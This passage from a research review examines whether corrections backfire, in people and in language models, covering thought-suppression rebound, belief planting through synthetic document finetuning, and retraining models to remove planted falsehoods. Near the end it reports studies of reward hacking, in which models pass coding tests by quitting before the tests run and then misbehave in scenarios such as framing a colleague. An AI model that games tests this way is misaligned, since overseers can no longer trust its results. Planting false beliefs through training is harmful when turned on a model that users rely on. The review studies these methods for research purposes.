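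That may even be sensible, because a reader who has never thought about the stadium learns from the denial that somebody suspects the claim is true, and a city government has a motive to deny it either way. The correction here is closer to introducing a belief than to strengthening an existing one, as with the people who read only the correction in Connor Desai and Reimers's warehouse experiment.

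### How noise can look like backfire

Backfire is hard to repeat, so the original findings may be due to how researchers measured belief. In a review by Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 37% of single-question measures had shown a backfire, compared with 8% of measures that combined several questions. Single-question measures accounted for 81% of all the backfires in the review.

A single question is usually less reliable than a set of seven, meaning the same person is more likely to answer it differently on another day. A misread word or a passing mood can shift one answer by several points, but these errors tend to cancel out over seven questions. Reliability is usually expressed as the correlation, r, between people's first and second answers, where 1 means everyone keeps the same rank.

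An unreliable measure can produce backfire through regression to the mean. People who give an extreme answer the first time do so partly by accident, and the accident is unlikely to repeat itself, so their next answer tends to be closer to the average. If the average and the spread of the answers stay the same, the expected second answer is

second answer = average + r × (first answer − average).

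Suppose that people rate a false claim at 5 out of 10 on average, and that one group starts at 1. With a reliability of 0.40, their expected second rating is 5 + 0.40 × (1 − 5) = 3.4, without any correction. Now add a correction that lowers everyone's rating by 1.5 points. The group ends at 1.9, which is higher than where it started, and a researcher who compares only before and after will report that the correction backfired. With a reliability of 0.85, the same group would have an expected rating of 1.6 without the correction and 0.1 with it, and the backfire is gone. (These numbers are invented, but Swire-Thompson and colleagues made the same point with simulated data.)

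Horne and colleagues measured the vaccine attitudes of 315 adults before and after a correction. The people most hostile to vaccines improved the most, while those who had been most favourable became less so. This appears to be regression to the mean, as Horne and colleagues concluded, because no theory of backfire predicts that correcting an anti-vaccine myth will put off vaccine enthusiasts.

A group that answers twice without a correction shows how often misconceptions increase anyway. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, 20% of the people who read an unrelated text had more misconceptions immediately afterwards than before, as did 20% of those who read a bare list of myths and 5% of those who read myths paired with facts. Someone who saw only the figure for the bare list might conclude that it had backfired for one reader in five.

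Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, tested the role of noise directly. In two experiments with 388 and 532 people, participants rated 21 false claims, either received corrections or did not, and rated the claims again three weeks later. The researchers defined each claim's backfire rate as the share of corrected participants whose belief rose by at least two points on a 0-to-10 scale. They used the uncorrected participants to measure how reliably people rated each claim.

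In the first experiment, the average backfire rate was about 13%, while 24% of uncorrected people showed as large a rise in belief. The second experiment had the same outcome. In both experiments, none of the 21 claims gained belief significantly more often with a correction than without one. Backfire rates ranged from under 5% to over 30% across claims, and reliability accounted for much of the difference. The claims that seemed to backfire most were generally the ones on which people gave inconsistent answers anyway. The correlation between a claim's reliability and its backfire rate was −.61 in the first experiment and −.73 in the second.

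Backfire rates had no detectable relation to how important people considered a claim, and strong prior belief did not make backfire more likely, which counts against the worldview explanation. Unfamiliar claims did have higher backfire rates, as the familiarity explanation predicts. But they also had the least reliable answers, and once the researchers controlled for reliability, unfamiliarity explained little or no additional backfire. With only 21 claims, it is hard to separate the effects of unfamiliarity and low reliability. People may also answer inconsistently because they have no settled opinion, in which case low reliability partly reflects the respondents and not just the question.

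Uncorrected people are also an imperfect comparison, because rating a claim twice makes it more familiar, and their belief did rise slightly over the three weeks. Swire-Thompson and colleagues therefore also compared the corrected people's final ratings with the uncorrected people's first ones. The corrected people's belief was still lower by more than one standard deviation. Only one claim in one experiment, that the British spread Marmite consists mainly of meat, went the other way, and the result was no longer significant after adjusting for the number of claims tested. Among 21 claims with no real effect, we would expect about one to cross the usual significance threshold by chance.

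Regression to the mean doesn't explain the original Iraq result, because Nyhan and Reifler measured belief only once and assigned the two versions of the story at random. The likelier problem is that only 33 conservatives answered one question, and a sample that small can easily split unevenly by luck. Only a large difference would be statistically significant in such a sample, so a chance result that reaches significance will look dramatic.

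### Why false beliefs last anyway

Corrections may occasionally backfire, mainly when people distrust the source, and even then the effect may appear on one measure and not on another. Far more often, corrections work only partly or for a short time. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, calls backfire effects "extremely rare in practice" and notes that even in his early work with Reifler they appeared in only two of five experiments.

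He thinks false beliefs persist for other reasons. One is that the effect of a correction can fade. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the figure had fallen back to its earlier level. Corrections also often don't reach the right people. Of those who read an article from an untrustworthy website that fact-checkers had examined before the 2016 election, only 3% also read the fact-check. And politicians and friendly media keep repeating false claims.

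A correction can also make people's factual beliefs more accurate without changing their opinions. Nyhan describes studies in which people accepted the corrected information but interpreted it to suit their politics, for example by blaming someone else for it, and their opinions sometimes didn't change.

Corrections may have side effects on beliefs they did not target. Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, showed people in the United States, France and South Africa false posts about the 2024 Olympics, each followed by a fact-check. About three weeks later, 606 of them rated the fact-checked claims no more accurate than new false claims. But they estimated that about two percentage points more of their fellow citizens would believe the fact-checked claims than the new ones.

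The difference is small, and most of it came from the American participants. It is also unclear whether the fact-checks caused it. Everyone who saw a fact-check had also seen the false post, and no group saw only the posts, so repetition alone could have produced the difference. If the fact-checks did cause it, people may have inferred that a claim worth debunking must have many believers.

It would be more worrying if corrections made people doubt true claims as well. *From emergence to amplification*, a 2026 review of ways to counter health misinformation, cites work by Hoes and colleagues in which fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation could make people more suspicious of all information. That is spillover in this report's terms, and a researcher who measured only belief in the false claims would count the result as a success.

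## Does trying to suppress a thought bring it back, in people or in models?

Corrections give people a reason to drop a claim, but psychologists have also studied people who are just trying not to think of something. Their best-known finding is that the thought comes back more often afterwards. If language models worked the same way, telling a model "never recommend 450°F" might make it more likely to recommend that temperature. Several teams have reported similar effects in models and cited the research on people as a reason to expect them. But the evidence for the effect in people is weaker than its reputation suggests, and most experiments on models can't separate the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of mentioning it.

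### The white bear

Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987), in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, had 34 students spend five-minute periods alone, saying whatever came to mind into a tape recorder. The students were told to try not to think of a white bear in one period, and to try to think of one in another. In both, they had to ring a bell whenever they thought of it. Half of the students began with the suppression period, and the rest ended with it.

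The students thought of the bear six or seven times in five minutes while trying not to, counting both bell rings and spoken mentions. Those who began by suppressing the thought then reported it 22.1 times when they were free to think about it, compared with 16.4 times for those who were free from the start. Their reports also became more frequent over the five minutes, whereas in every other period reports became less frequent. Psychologists call an increase after suppression the rebound effect, and distinguish it from immediate enhancement, which occurs while people are still trying to suppress the thought.

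Both groups heard about the bear, so merely mentioning it is unlikely to explain the difference. (The match isn't perfect. By the time they were free to think of the bear, the students who suppressed first had heard two instructions about it, and the others only one.)

In a second experiment, some students were also told to think of a red Volkswagen if the bear came to mind. Afterwards, these students reported thinking of the bear 21.0 times, compared with 34.1 for those who suppressed without the Volkswagen and 15.5 for those who had not yet suppressed anything. Wegner and his colleagues thought that people without an assigned distraction turn to whatever is around them, such as a light switch, and that each of these things later reminds them of the bear, so a single distraction leaves fewer reminders.

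Wegner later proposed a more general explanation called ironic process theory, summarised in *Taming the white bear* (Wallaert, Ward and Mann, 2023). In this theory, suppression involves two processes. One is a deliberate, effortful search for other things to think about. The other is almost automatic and checks now and then whether the unwanted thought has appeared. But checking for thoughts of a white bear requires keeping the idea of one accessible.

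The theory predicts that suppression will fail in two situations. If someone has to memorise a nine-digit number while trying not to think of the bear, the deliberate search weakens but the monitoring continues, so the thought returns. When people stop trying to suppress the thought, the search ends but the thought is still easily accessible, which would produce the rebound.

One competing explanation for the effect is that people resist orders. Wallaert and colleagues told some students to try not to think of a white bear but to "feel free" to if they needed to. Under a heavy mental load, these students suppressed the thought more successfully than those who got the usual instruction. If resistance causes part of the effect, that part has no obvious counterpart in a language model.

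### How well the effect has held up

A 2020 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues gave the theory mixed support. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) reviews its results alongside those of two earlier meta-analyses. While people are suppressing a thought, they generally have it less often than people who aren't suppressing it, and suppression seems to make the thought more frequent right away only under mental load. Afterwards, people who suppressed the thought have it more often on average, a rebound of small to medium size, but in 46% of the cases that Wang and colleagues analysed, they had it less often.

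Wang and colleagues also found that smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign that small studies without an effect have stayed unpublished. After they corrected for this small-study bias, the rebound was no longer statistically significant, but people's success at suppressing thoughts during the attempt remained significant.

The method has problems too. It relies on people to report their own thoughts, and it is unclear whether a passing thought about the instruction counts as thinking of a bear. Mamat, Levy and Bayley (2024), in *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing*, add that telling people to ring a bell "every time" implies they will fail. They also suspect that some of the effect of mental load comes from switching between tasks, which interrupts the suppression. They want therapists to take suppression more seriously, so they are not neutral,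 but these objections are reasonable.

The main rival method, Think/No-Think, gives the opposite result. People learn several dozen pairs of words. The experimenter then shows them the first word of most pairs and asks them either to recall the second word or to keep it from coming to mind. The remaining pairs serve as a baseline. In a final surprise memory test, people usually remember the suppressed words less well than the baseline words.

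Some of these tests use a new cue for the suppressed word. Someone who has suppressed "roach" when shown its original partner may now see "insect" and the letter r. This resembles a downstream measure, since a memory that one cue no longer brings up might still come up with another. People usually show forgetting on these tests too, though less reliably. Niczyporuk reports that two meta-analyses found small-to-moderate forgetting in healthy people, with less sign of publication bias than in the white bear studies. One of the meta-analyses found no significant forgetting in people with mental health problems, and several individual experiments have failed to find it in healthy people.

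In *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, Mamat and Anderson (2023) used a version of this procedure on real worries. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 120 adults in 16 countries listed neutral events and events they feared might happen to them, and chose a cue word for each. Over three days of online sessions, 61 practised suppressing some of their fears, and 59 did the same with neutral events. They saw each cue for four seconds, recognised the event it stood for, and then tried to block any thought or image of it. They did this 36 times per event.

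Immediately after the training, people recalled fewer details of the suppressed events than of baseline events, which they had listed but not practised on. Six of the 61 people who suppressed fears reported that those fears had become more vivid, but five reported the same about baseline fears, so there was little sign of a rebound. Three months later, 14 people rated their suppressed fears as more vivid than before the training, and 21 did so for their baseline fears. By then the extra forgetting had disappeared, so the training had no detectable lasting effect on the memories in either direction.

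White bear and Think/No-Think studies differ in ways that could explain their different results. White bear participants try to avoid one thought for minutes, while Think/No-Think participants try to avoid a dozen or so thoughts for a few seconds each. Also, only the white bear instructions name the thought to avoid. Anderson and Huddleston, who favour Think/No-Think, consider this the worst flaw of the white bear studies, because participants have to remember the thought while trying to avoid it. Niczyporuk replies that participants still mostly manage to suppress the thought of the bear, and that people troubled by a thought in everyday life usually know what it is.

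She considers the Think/No-Think evidence stronger because the results are easier to repeat and the measures are more objective. That seems right, although the methods don't measure quite the same thing. A person could fail to recall a word in a test and still have it come to mind unprompted later, so forgetting doesn't strictly rule out a rebound. But the evidence for a rebound in people is an average effect that is no longer significant after correction for small-study bias. Healthy people can usually keep a thought away while they are trying to, unless they are busy with something else, and nobody has convincingly shown that the thought comes back more strongly afterward.

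### ReboundBench

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for the effect in nine open language models, from GPT-2 Small to models with 20 billion parameters. They built ReboundBench, a set of about 5,000 prompts made from a template. Each prompt contains a topic, an instruction to avoid a certain word, and then some distracting text. In one, the topic is farm animals, the forbidden word is "sheep", and the distracting text is about cows and pigs. They measured the probability that the model gives the forbidden word as the next token.

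The distracting text stands in for mental load. It is 0 to 1,024 tokens long and is one of three kinds: coherent text about the topic, grammatical filler with little content, or restatements of the surrounding text.

Mann and colleagues express the probability p of the forbidden word as surprisal, in bits:

surprisal = −log₂ p.

A word with a probability of 1 in 64 has a surprisal of 6 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Every halving of the probability adds one bit. The rebound score is then

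rebound = average surprisal after the longest distractions − surprisal after this distraction.

In an invented example, "sheep" has a probability of 1 in 64 shortly after the ban and 1 in 1,024 after the longest distractions, which serve as the baseline. The score is 10 − 6 = 4 bits. Mann and colleagues would count this as a rebound because the word is sixteen times as likely shortly after the ban as at the baseline.

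Eight of the nine models showed clear rebounds by this measure. Text about the topic generally produced the strongest rebounds and restatements the weakest, but the order varied. Summed over all lengths, the rebound in Qwen3-14B was larger with filler (3.64) than with text about the topic (2.33), and in Bloom-560M restatements had about as much effect as text about the topic. The exception, GPT-OSS-20B, had totals between 0.00 and 0.15, compared with 0.21 to 4.35 for the other models. Mann and colleagues suggest that its architecture or a larger share of synthetic training data might be responsible, but they did not test either idea.

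The researchers also looked for the cause of the rebound inside Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has more than a thousand attention heads. These components determine which earlier tokens the model draws on at each step. The researchers disabled the heads one at a time and measured how the probability of the forbidden word changed. About 27% of the heads made the word more likely, 30% made it less likely, and the rest had little effect. Between 15 and 20 heads, mostly in the middle layers, accounted for at least 80% of the rebound.

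### Forbidding a word or just mentioning it

The rebound score's baseline doesn't separate the effect of banning a word from the effect of mentioning it. Mann and colleagues compare each prompt with the same kind of prompt after the longest distractions, assuming that the ban has worn off by then and the word's probability has returned to its natural level. But language models tend to repeat words that appeared shortly before, and that effect has worn off by then too, so a sentence praising sheep might well produce the same decline.

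The results fit this simpler explanation. In all eight models, and with all three kinds of distracting text, the rebound fell to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of text lengths. If the distracting text worked like mental load, ironic process theory would instead predict that longer text lets the forbidden word through more often. Several of the models, including GPT-2 Small and Pythia-410M, were also trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions, so they may process "do not mention sheep" as little more than a sentence containing the word "sheep".

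A mention-only control would separate the two explanations. This prompt would name the word in the same place without forbidding or requesting it, for example "The previous passage was about sheep." If the word had a probability of 1 in 16 after that sentence and 1 in 64 after the ban, the ban would have cut the probability to a quarter of what a mention alone produces, even though 1 in 64 counts as a four-bit rebound on ReboundBench.

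Mann and colleagues define a second score that compares the ban with a neutral prompt. However, the neutral prompt leaves out the whole sentence containing the ban, and nothing else in the template names the word, so the score compares forbidding a word with never mentioning it. The evidence about attention heads is ambiguous in the same way, because a head that copies any recent word would also seem to cause a rebound when that word is forbidden.

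Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often banning a word makes a model more likely to say it. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers, each with and without an instruction not to use the expected answer, such as "beans" for "Spill the ___". The ban raised the probability of the forbidden word for about 16% of the questions.

The ban's effect depended on how likely the word was to begin with. When its original probability was at least 80%, the ban lowered it by about 56 percentage points on average, although the model still used the word in 44% of its answers. When the original probability was under 20%, it barely changed on average. In 62 of those low-probability questions, the forbidden word was the model's most likely answer under the ban, and its probability had risen by 41 points on average. But selecting the questions where the word appeared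 also selects those where its probability rose, since a probability that starts near zero has little room to fall.

Rana's experiment has no mention-only control either, so the increases may come from naming the word. Its results also give reason for caution about explanations based on attention. The model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern doesn't by itself explain why the ban failed.

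### What remains active inside the model

Ramnauth and Scassellati came closer to having a mention-only control when they compared absent, forbidden and openly discussed concepts. They used 17 concepts, including white bears, knives and passwords, in 136 contexts. For example, a prompt might only ask for a description of an arctic environment, or it might also instruct the model to include a white bear, not to mention one, or not to mention something unrelated, such as flowers. The table gives average probe scores for Llama-3.1-8B, where a higher score means that the probe detects the concept more strongly.

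| Layer | Concept absent | Concept forbidden | Concept requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 32 (last) | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The forbidden concept matches the requested one only in the early layers, and after that it scores slightly lower. Another set of probes, which read only the last token of the text, scored the forbidden concept at 0.67 and the requested one at 0.37 at layer 3. In the early layers, these probes may be picking up the words that came just before, because the instruction "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept, whereas "Include white bear in the description" ends with other words. The requested concept also scored slightly below the absent one, which suggests that something other than suppression explains the gap.

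In all three models that Ramnauth and Scassellati tested, the concept remained readable even when the prompt forbade it only by description, as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". Its scores fell between those for absent and requested concepts. The prompt therefore doesn't have to contain the word for the concept to be readable, although the description brings the same animal to mind.

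A weakness of this comparison is that a request to include white bears both mentions them and gives the model a reason to prepare to write about them. A ban could leave the concept more active than a neutral mention would, but less active than a request would. Ramnauth and Scassellati found no consistent rebound, but their design could have missed one of this kind.

They also checked whether forbidden concepts appeared in the model's text. None of the answers under a direct ban named the concept, compared with 10% when the prompt didn't mention it. However, they excluded answers that broke the ban, and only 375 of 408 remained. If all 33 missing answers had named the concept, the true rate would be about 8%, only slightly below the 10% rate without a ban.

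The remaining answers were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than answers to prompts that didn't mention it (0.284 compared with 0.275 on a similarity scale). But a ban on something unrelated produced a higher score, 0.299. Telling the model not to mention flowers brought its arctic descriptions closer to white bears than telling it not to mention white bears did. Part of this difference is an artefact, because answers that named the bear were kept in the flower group but removed from the white bear group. Even so, the increase isn't evidence that banning a concept makes it stronger, since it also occurs when the ban is on something else.

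Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a test closer to Wegner's instruction. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". They then measured how closely the activations matched a pattern associated with the word. In every model, the match was stronger when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. But most models told not to think about the word still showed more of the pattern than they did for words the prompt never mentioned.

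Here again, the forbidden concept left a weaker trace than the requested one. In Claude Opus 4.1, one of the newer models in the experiment, the representation faded to the baseline by the final layer, where it could no longer affect the next word. In the older Claude 3 models it did not fade completely. The researchers also tried sentences that only mention the word in passing, such as "I often think about" it. Negating these sentences made much less difference than negating the instruction, or none. The researchers did not use these sentences to test whether an order not to think of a word leaves a stronger trace than a passing mention.

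### When the model has to hide an answer

The most promising evidence for a rebound within a prompt comes from a different task, because its prompts contain the same information with and without the ban. Developers sometimes have a question and a good answer but no reasoning to connect them, so they show a model both and ask it to write the reasoning. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary request of this kind with one that told the model not to reveal the answer until the end.

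Peng and colleagues measured how much the answer influenced the model's written reasoning by calculating its uncertainty about each next token with and without the answer in the prompt, then taking the difference. A larger difference means the answer has more influence on what comes next. Telling the model to hide the answer raised this score from 47.5 to 52.5, while the overlap in wording between the reasoning and the answer fell slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2. The answer was a little less visible in the reasoning but apparently had more influence on it. They explain this with ironic process theory, arguing that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid giving it away.

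However, the score could rise without the answer having any more influence on the writing. Once a piece of reasoning has stated the answer, a model can read it there even if the prompt doesn't contain it, so the difference between the two calculations shrinks. If the reasoning states the answer later or not at all, the difference lasts longer. Ruling this out would require comparing the scores only up to the point where the answer first appears.

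Peng and colleagues had more success when they gave the model something else to do. They first had it write an outline of abstract steps, such as planning, inference and checking, and then fill in the reasoning. The steering score fell to 33.3 and the overlap in wording to 30.3. This resembles the use of the red Volkswagen as a replacement thought, and the way the warehouse readers relied less on the paint and gas once they had another cause for the fire.

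### A ban in the prompt and a change to the parameters

A prompt that bans a word acts through the model's activations. Rana showed this by taking questions where the ban had worked and replacing the activations in one late layer with those from the same question without the ban. This raised the probability of the banned word by as much as 38 percentage points.

These experiments all measure the forbidden concept while the ban is still in the prompt. None of them includes a period after suppression, like the one in which Wegner's students were free to think of the bear. Despite its name, ReboundBench tests for what psychologists call immediate enhancement.

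The effects of removal training, by contrast, carry over to every later prompt. When a customer asks for oven software, the request doesn't mention 450°F or tell the model to avoid it, so the model has no recent mention to copy and no instruction to monitor. The explanation that fits most of the apparent rebounds in prompts doesn't apply here. If the wrong setting still became more common than after neutral training, the cause would have to be a change that the training made to the parameters. Experiments with bans in prompts can't show whether that happens.

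Text that a model writes under a ban can affect the parameters of other models if developers train them on it. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on reasoning from their experiment. On a test of open-ended requests, the model scored 52.8 after training on reasoning written under their strictest ban, compared with 50.8 after training on ordinary reasoning. On a test of longer conversations, it scored lower with the banned-condition reasoning, at 33.0 compared with 38.2. Both tests measure general ability, so the results show spillover but leave open whether training can strengthen the particular belief it is meant to remove.

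## What remains when a trained-in falsehood is corrected by more training?

Finding out what a model would be like if it had never read a particular falsehood on the web would require pretraining it again without the pages responsible. Researchers who study corrections therefore plant a false belief in a model and then try to train it out. The results are useful only if the planted belief behaves like one learned in ordinary training, because getting a model to stop repeating a sentence reveals little about removing a belief.

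### Planting a belief

Synthetic document finetuning begins with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false claim is true. The description includes background, supporting reasons and consequences, so that the documents based on it agree with one another. A language model then lists kinds of documents that might mention the claim (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), produces ideas for each kind, writes the documents, and criticises and revises them. To plant a claim such as the one about cakes, Slocum and colleagues trained Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, using the same training method as in pretraining.

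The web pages and a tag at the start of each synthetic document help keep the planted claim out of unrelated answers, where the finetuned models otherwise brought it up too readily. The models read the tag but don't learn to write it. Varied documents also mattered a great deal, because a belief trained in with paraphrases of the original description carried over less well to related tasks.

For comparison, Slocum and colleagues also tried stating the claim in a persuasive prompt and using AlphaEdit, which makes small, targeted changes to the model's parameters so that it associates a subject with a different fact.

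### Three tests of depth

Slocum and colleagues count a belief as deep if the model uses it in related tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally the same way as genuine knowledge.

Use in related tasks, such as writing the oven software, is the weakest of these tests. Finetuned models generally acted on the planted claims, but so did models that had only read the claim in their prompt. A model may act on a claim simply because someone told it to. (Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed even here. They often picked up one consequence of the claim without the rest.)

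When challenged, finetuned models mostly kept the false claim, while prompted models often gave it up. The researchers told models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked models to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against it over four turns of conversation. Some finetuned models tried to persuade their opponent with details from the documents. Longer reasoning made little difference. In one transcript, Qwen3-32B noted that 350°F is the common advice and then settled on 450°F.

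The researchers examined the models' internal activity with a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements. For most planted claims, the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. But it did the same for prompted models, which dropped the claim under pressure, so fooling an ordinary probe isn't strong evidence of belief. The researchers therefore planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained a stricter probe, which had to recognise planted falsehoods on topics it hadn't been trained on.

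| Kind of planted claim | Example | When challenged | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly kept | Missed all of them |
| Event before the data ends | In 2022 the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf | Mostly kept | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly kept | Generally detected |
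| Flat contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Often dropped | Generally detected |

The model often favoured the false version of the claims about recent events before any training, so those claims began with an advantage. The model may also still believe a claim that the probe detects, because the stricter probe appears to have relied partly on how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

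Planted beliefs can also leave traces that natural ones probably don't. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations before and after finetuning, using only the first few tokens of random web text. The difference was often enough to identify the topic of the finetuning. When the researchers added this difference to the activations of a model trained on false baking facts and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it produced text that read more like a baking manual. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the traces, though in some cases it also weakened the planted belief. Planted beliefs that leave such traces might be easier to correct than beliefs from pretraining.

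### An old association under a new belief

A model can pass the behavioural tests for a planted belief and still keep an older association. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program quit before the tests run. Earlier research had found that models that learn to cheat this way can start to misbehave in unrelated situations. Describing the cheating as acceptable in the training prompt can prevent this wider misbehaviour.

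Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection in advance by planting a belief. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then expressed this view more often on every behavioural test, including debate. Next they trained it on coding problems with faulty tests, which it could pass by cheating, and measured its misconduct in scenarios such as one where it could frame a colleague. Models that learned to cheat after training on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without the documents.

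Training meant to weaken the link between cheating and misconduct may therefore have strengthened it, as Jose and Stastny suggest, even though the models' answers to direct questions indicated that it had worked. This is close to a rebound but doesn't establish one, because the comparison models skipped the document stage when they should have trained on an equal number of unrelated documents. The models trained on the documents also learned to cheat sooner, so they spent more of the later training cheating.

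In another experiment, Jose and Stastny's documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances, and models that learned to cheat did later show those stances. Adding an association seems easier than overriding one, which is a problem for corrections because they have to override what the model already learned.

### How Guess the Capital works

Tian and Rizoiu built a guessing game, Guess the Capital, to test whether a false fact in a model's direct answers also affects its decisions. They trained copies of two small Qwen models on 465 true statements about each of 43 capitals, plus up to 1,000 extra statements about each of eleven target countries. In the misled copy's training text, the extra statements named a false capital, such as Berlin for France. In a control copy's text, they named the true capital, in the same positions and sentence templates. Another control repeated the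 truthful training with a different random seed, to measure how much two truthfully trained models disagree by chance.

The game uses a board of eight city cards: the true capital, the false one and six others. A fixed program sends the trained model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is among four named cities. The model isn't shown the board or told that its answers are used to make a decision, and it hasn't been trained on the game.

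The program allows for the possibility that a model generally prefers one answer to the other. For each group of four cities S, it takes the log probability of "true" minus the log probability of "false", written ℓ(S). It does the same for the remaining four cities, S′, and computes

p = σ(½[ℓ(S) − ℓ(S′)]),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If p is at least ½, the answer counts as yes.

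Each card has its own pattern of seven correct answers, and any two patterns differ in exactly four places. The program chooses the card whose pattern is closest to the model's answers, so a single wrong answer never changes the choice. The following example uses made-up boards and answers, but the patterns obey the game's rules.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
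| Pattern for Paris | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Pattern for Berlin | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Pattern for Rome | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| A model's answers | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

Four questions (1, 2, 5 and 6) distinguish Paris from Berlin. This model answered two of them as if the capital were Paris and two as if it were Berlin. Its answers differ in two places from each of the Paris, Berlin and Rome patterns. The program breaks the tie by how confident the answers were, and might well pick Rome, so a planted belief in Berlin can lead to a wrong choice other than Berlin.

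### Direct answers and decisions come apart

After 1,000 extra statements per country, the eight misled models almost always preferred the false capital when asked directly. In the game, however, they chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the truthfully trained controls did. The table shows four of the models, with the control's figure first in each pair.

| Model | Direct preference for false capital | False capital chosen in game | True capital chosen in game |
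|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

Part of the gap comes from the program, which tolerates a stray answer in either direction. But the gap existed before the program combined the answers. On a single question that distinguished the two capitals, the smallest Qwen model chose the answer that fit the false capital on 42% of boards, compared with 27 to 29% for its controls. When asked directly, the same model had preferred the false capital every time.

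A model may also manage a task without using the false fact. Tian and Rizoiu asked misled models about the currency or continent of a country's capital. When asked only for the currency, one model gave the euro for France. When told to name the capital first, it answered "London" and then "Pound Sterling". Across 231 such questions, three misled models gave the false city's currency or continent 63 times when they named the capital first, and once when they answered directly. The two formats differ in other ways too, and in many of these cases the truthfully trained controls couldn't do the task reliably. Still, this is a plausible explanation of how a falsehood can be harmless in one task and affect a model's answers in another.

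The opposite gap matters more when checking a correction, because a model can answer correctly and still have moved a long way towards the falsehood. With 500 extra statements per country instead of 1,000, the smallest Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But on the boards for those cases, it switched from the true capital to the false one 26 times, while two truthfully trained models differed in this way on only about three boards.

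The direct scores explain why. In the controls, the true capital in these passing cases was about a hundred million times as probable per token as the false one, but after the false training it was only about 1.2 times as probable. A test that checks only which capital scores higher would show no change.

### Correcting the capitals

In the main correction experiment, Tian and Rizoiu used Qwen2.5-1.5B and planted the falsehoods more thoroughly, replacing every true statement about eleven target capitals with a false one rather than just adding false statements. They rotated the cities so that each false capital was the true capital of another target country. Clean copies of the model trained on the true statements. Both kinds of model then trained for 2,048 more steps, either on true statements about the targets (correction) or on background text that left the targets out (neutral training).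 The researchers ran the experiment three times, each with a different set of capitals.

After correction, the misled models preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100% of direct comparisons. A developer who checked only those answers would have concluded that the falsehood was gone. But in the game, the misled models chose the true capital on just 10.8% of boards, compared with the 12.5% expected from picking cards at random. Clean models that had been through the same correction chose it on 88.4%.

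The result is odd because the misled models played the game well before the correction, scoring between 81 and 94%. The false training had changed their answers but left most of their decisions unaffected. Their decisions became much worse when further training corrected those answers.

Extra training can damage a model whatever it contains, so Tian and Rizoiu subtract that effect. They write G for the percentage of boards on which a model chooses the true capital, P for models that started out misled (or "poisoned"), A for clean ones, and "replay" for the neutral training:

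Δ = (G_P,correction − G_P,replay) − (G_A,correction − G_A,replay).

Δ is the effect of correction on misled models minus its effect on clean models, where each effect is the score after correction minus the score after an equal amount of neutral training. Subtracting the effect on clean models accounts for anything the correction does to a model that had nothing to correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misled models score 15% after correction and 75% after neutral training, while clean models score 85% and 90%. Then Δ = (15 − 75) − (85 − 90) = −55 points, meaning that correction lowered the misled models' score by 55 points more than the clean models' score. In the three actual runs, Δ was −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4.

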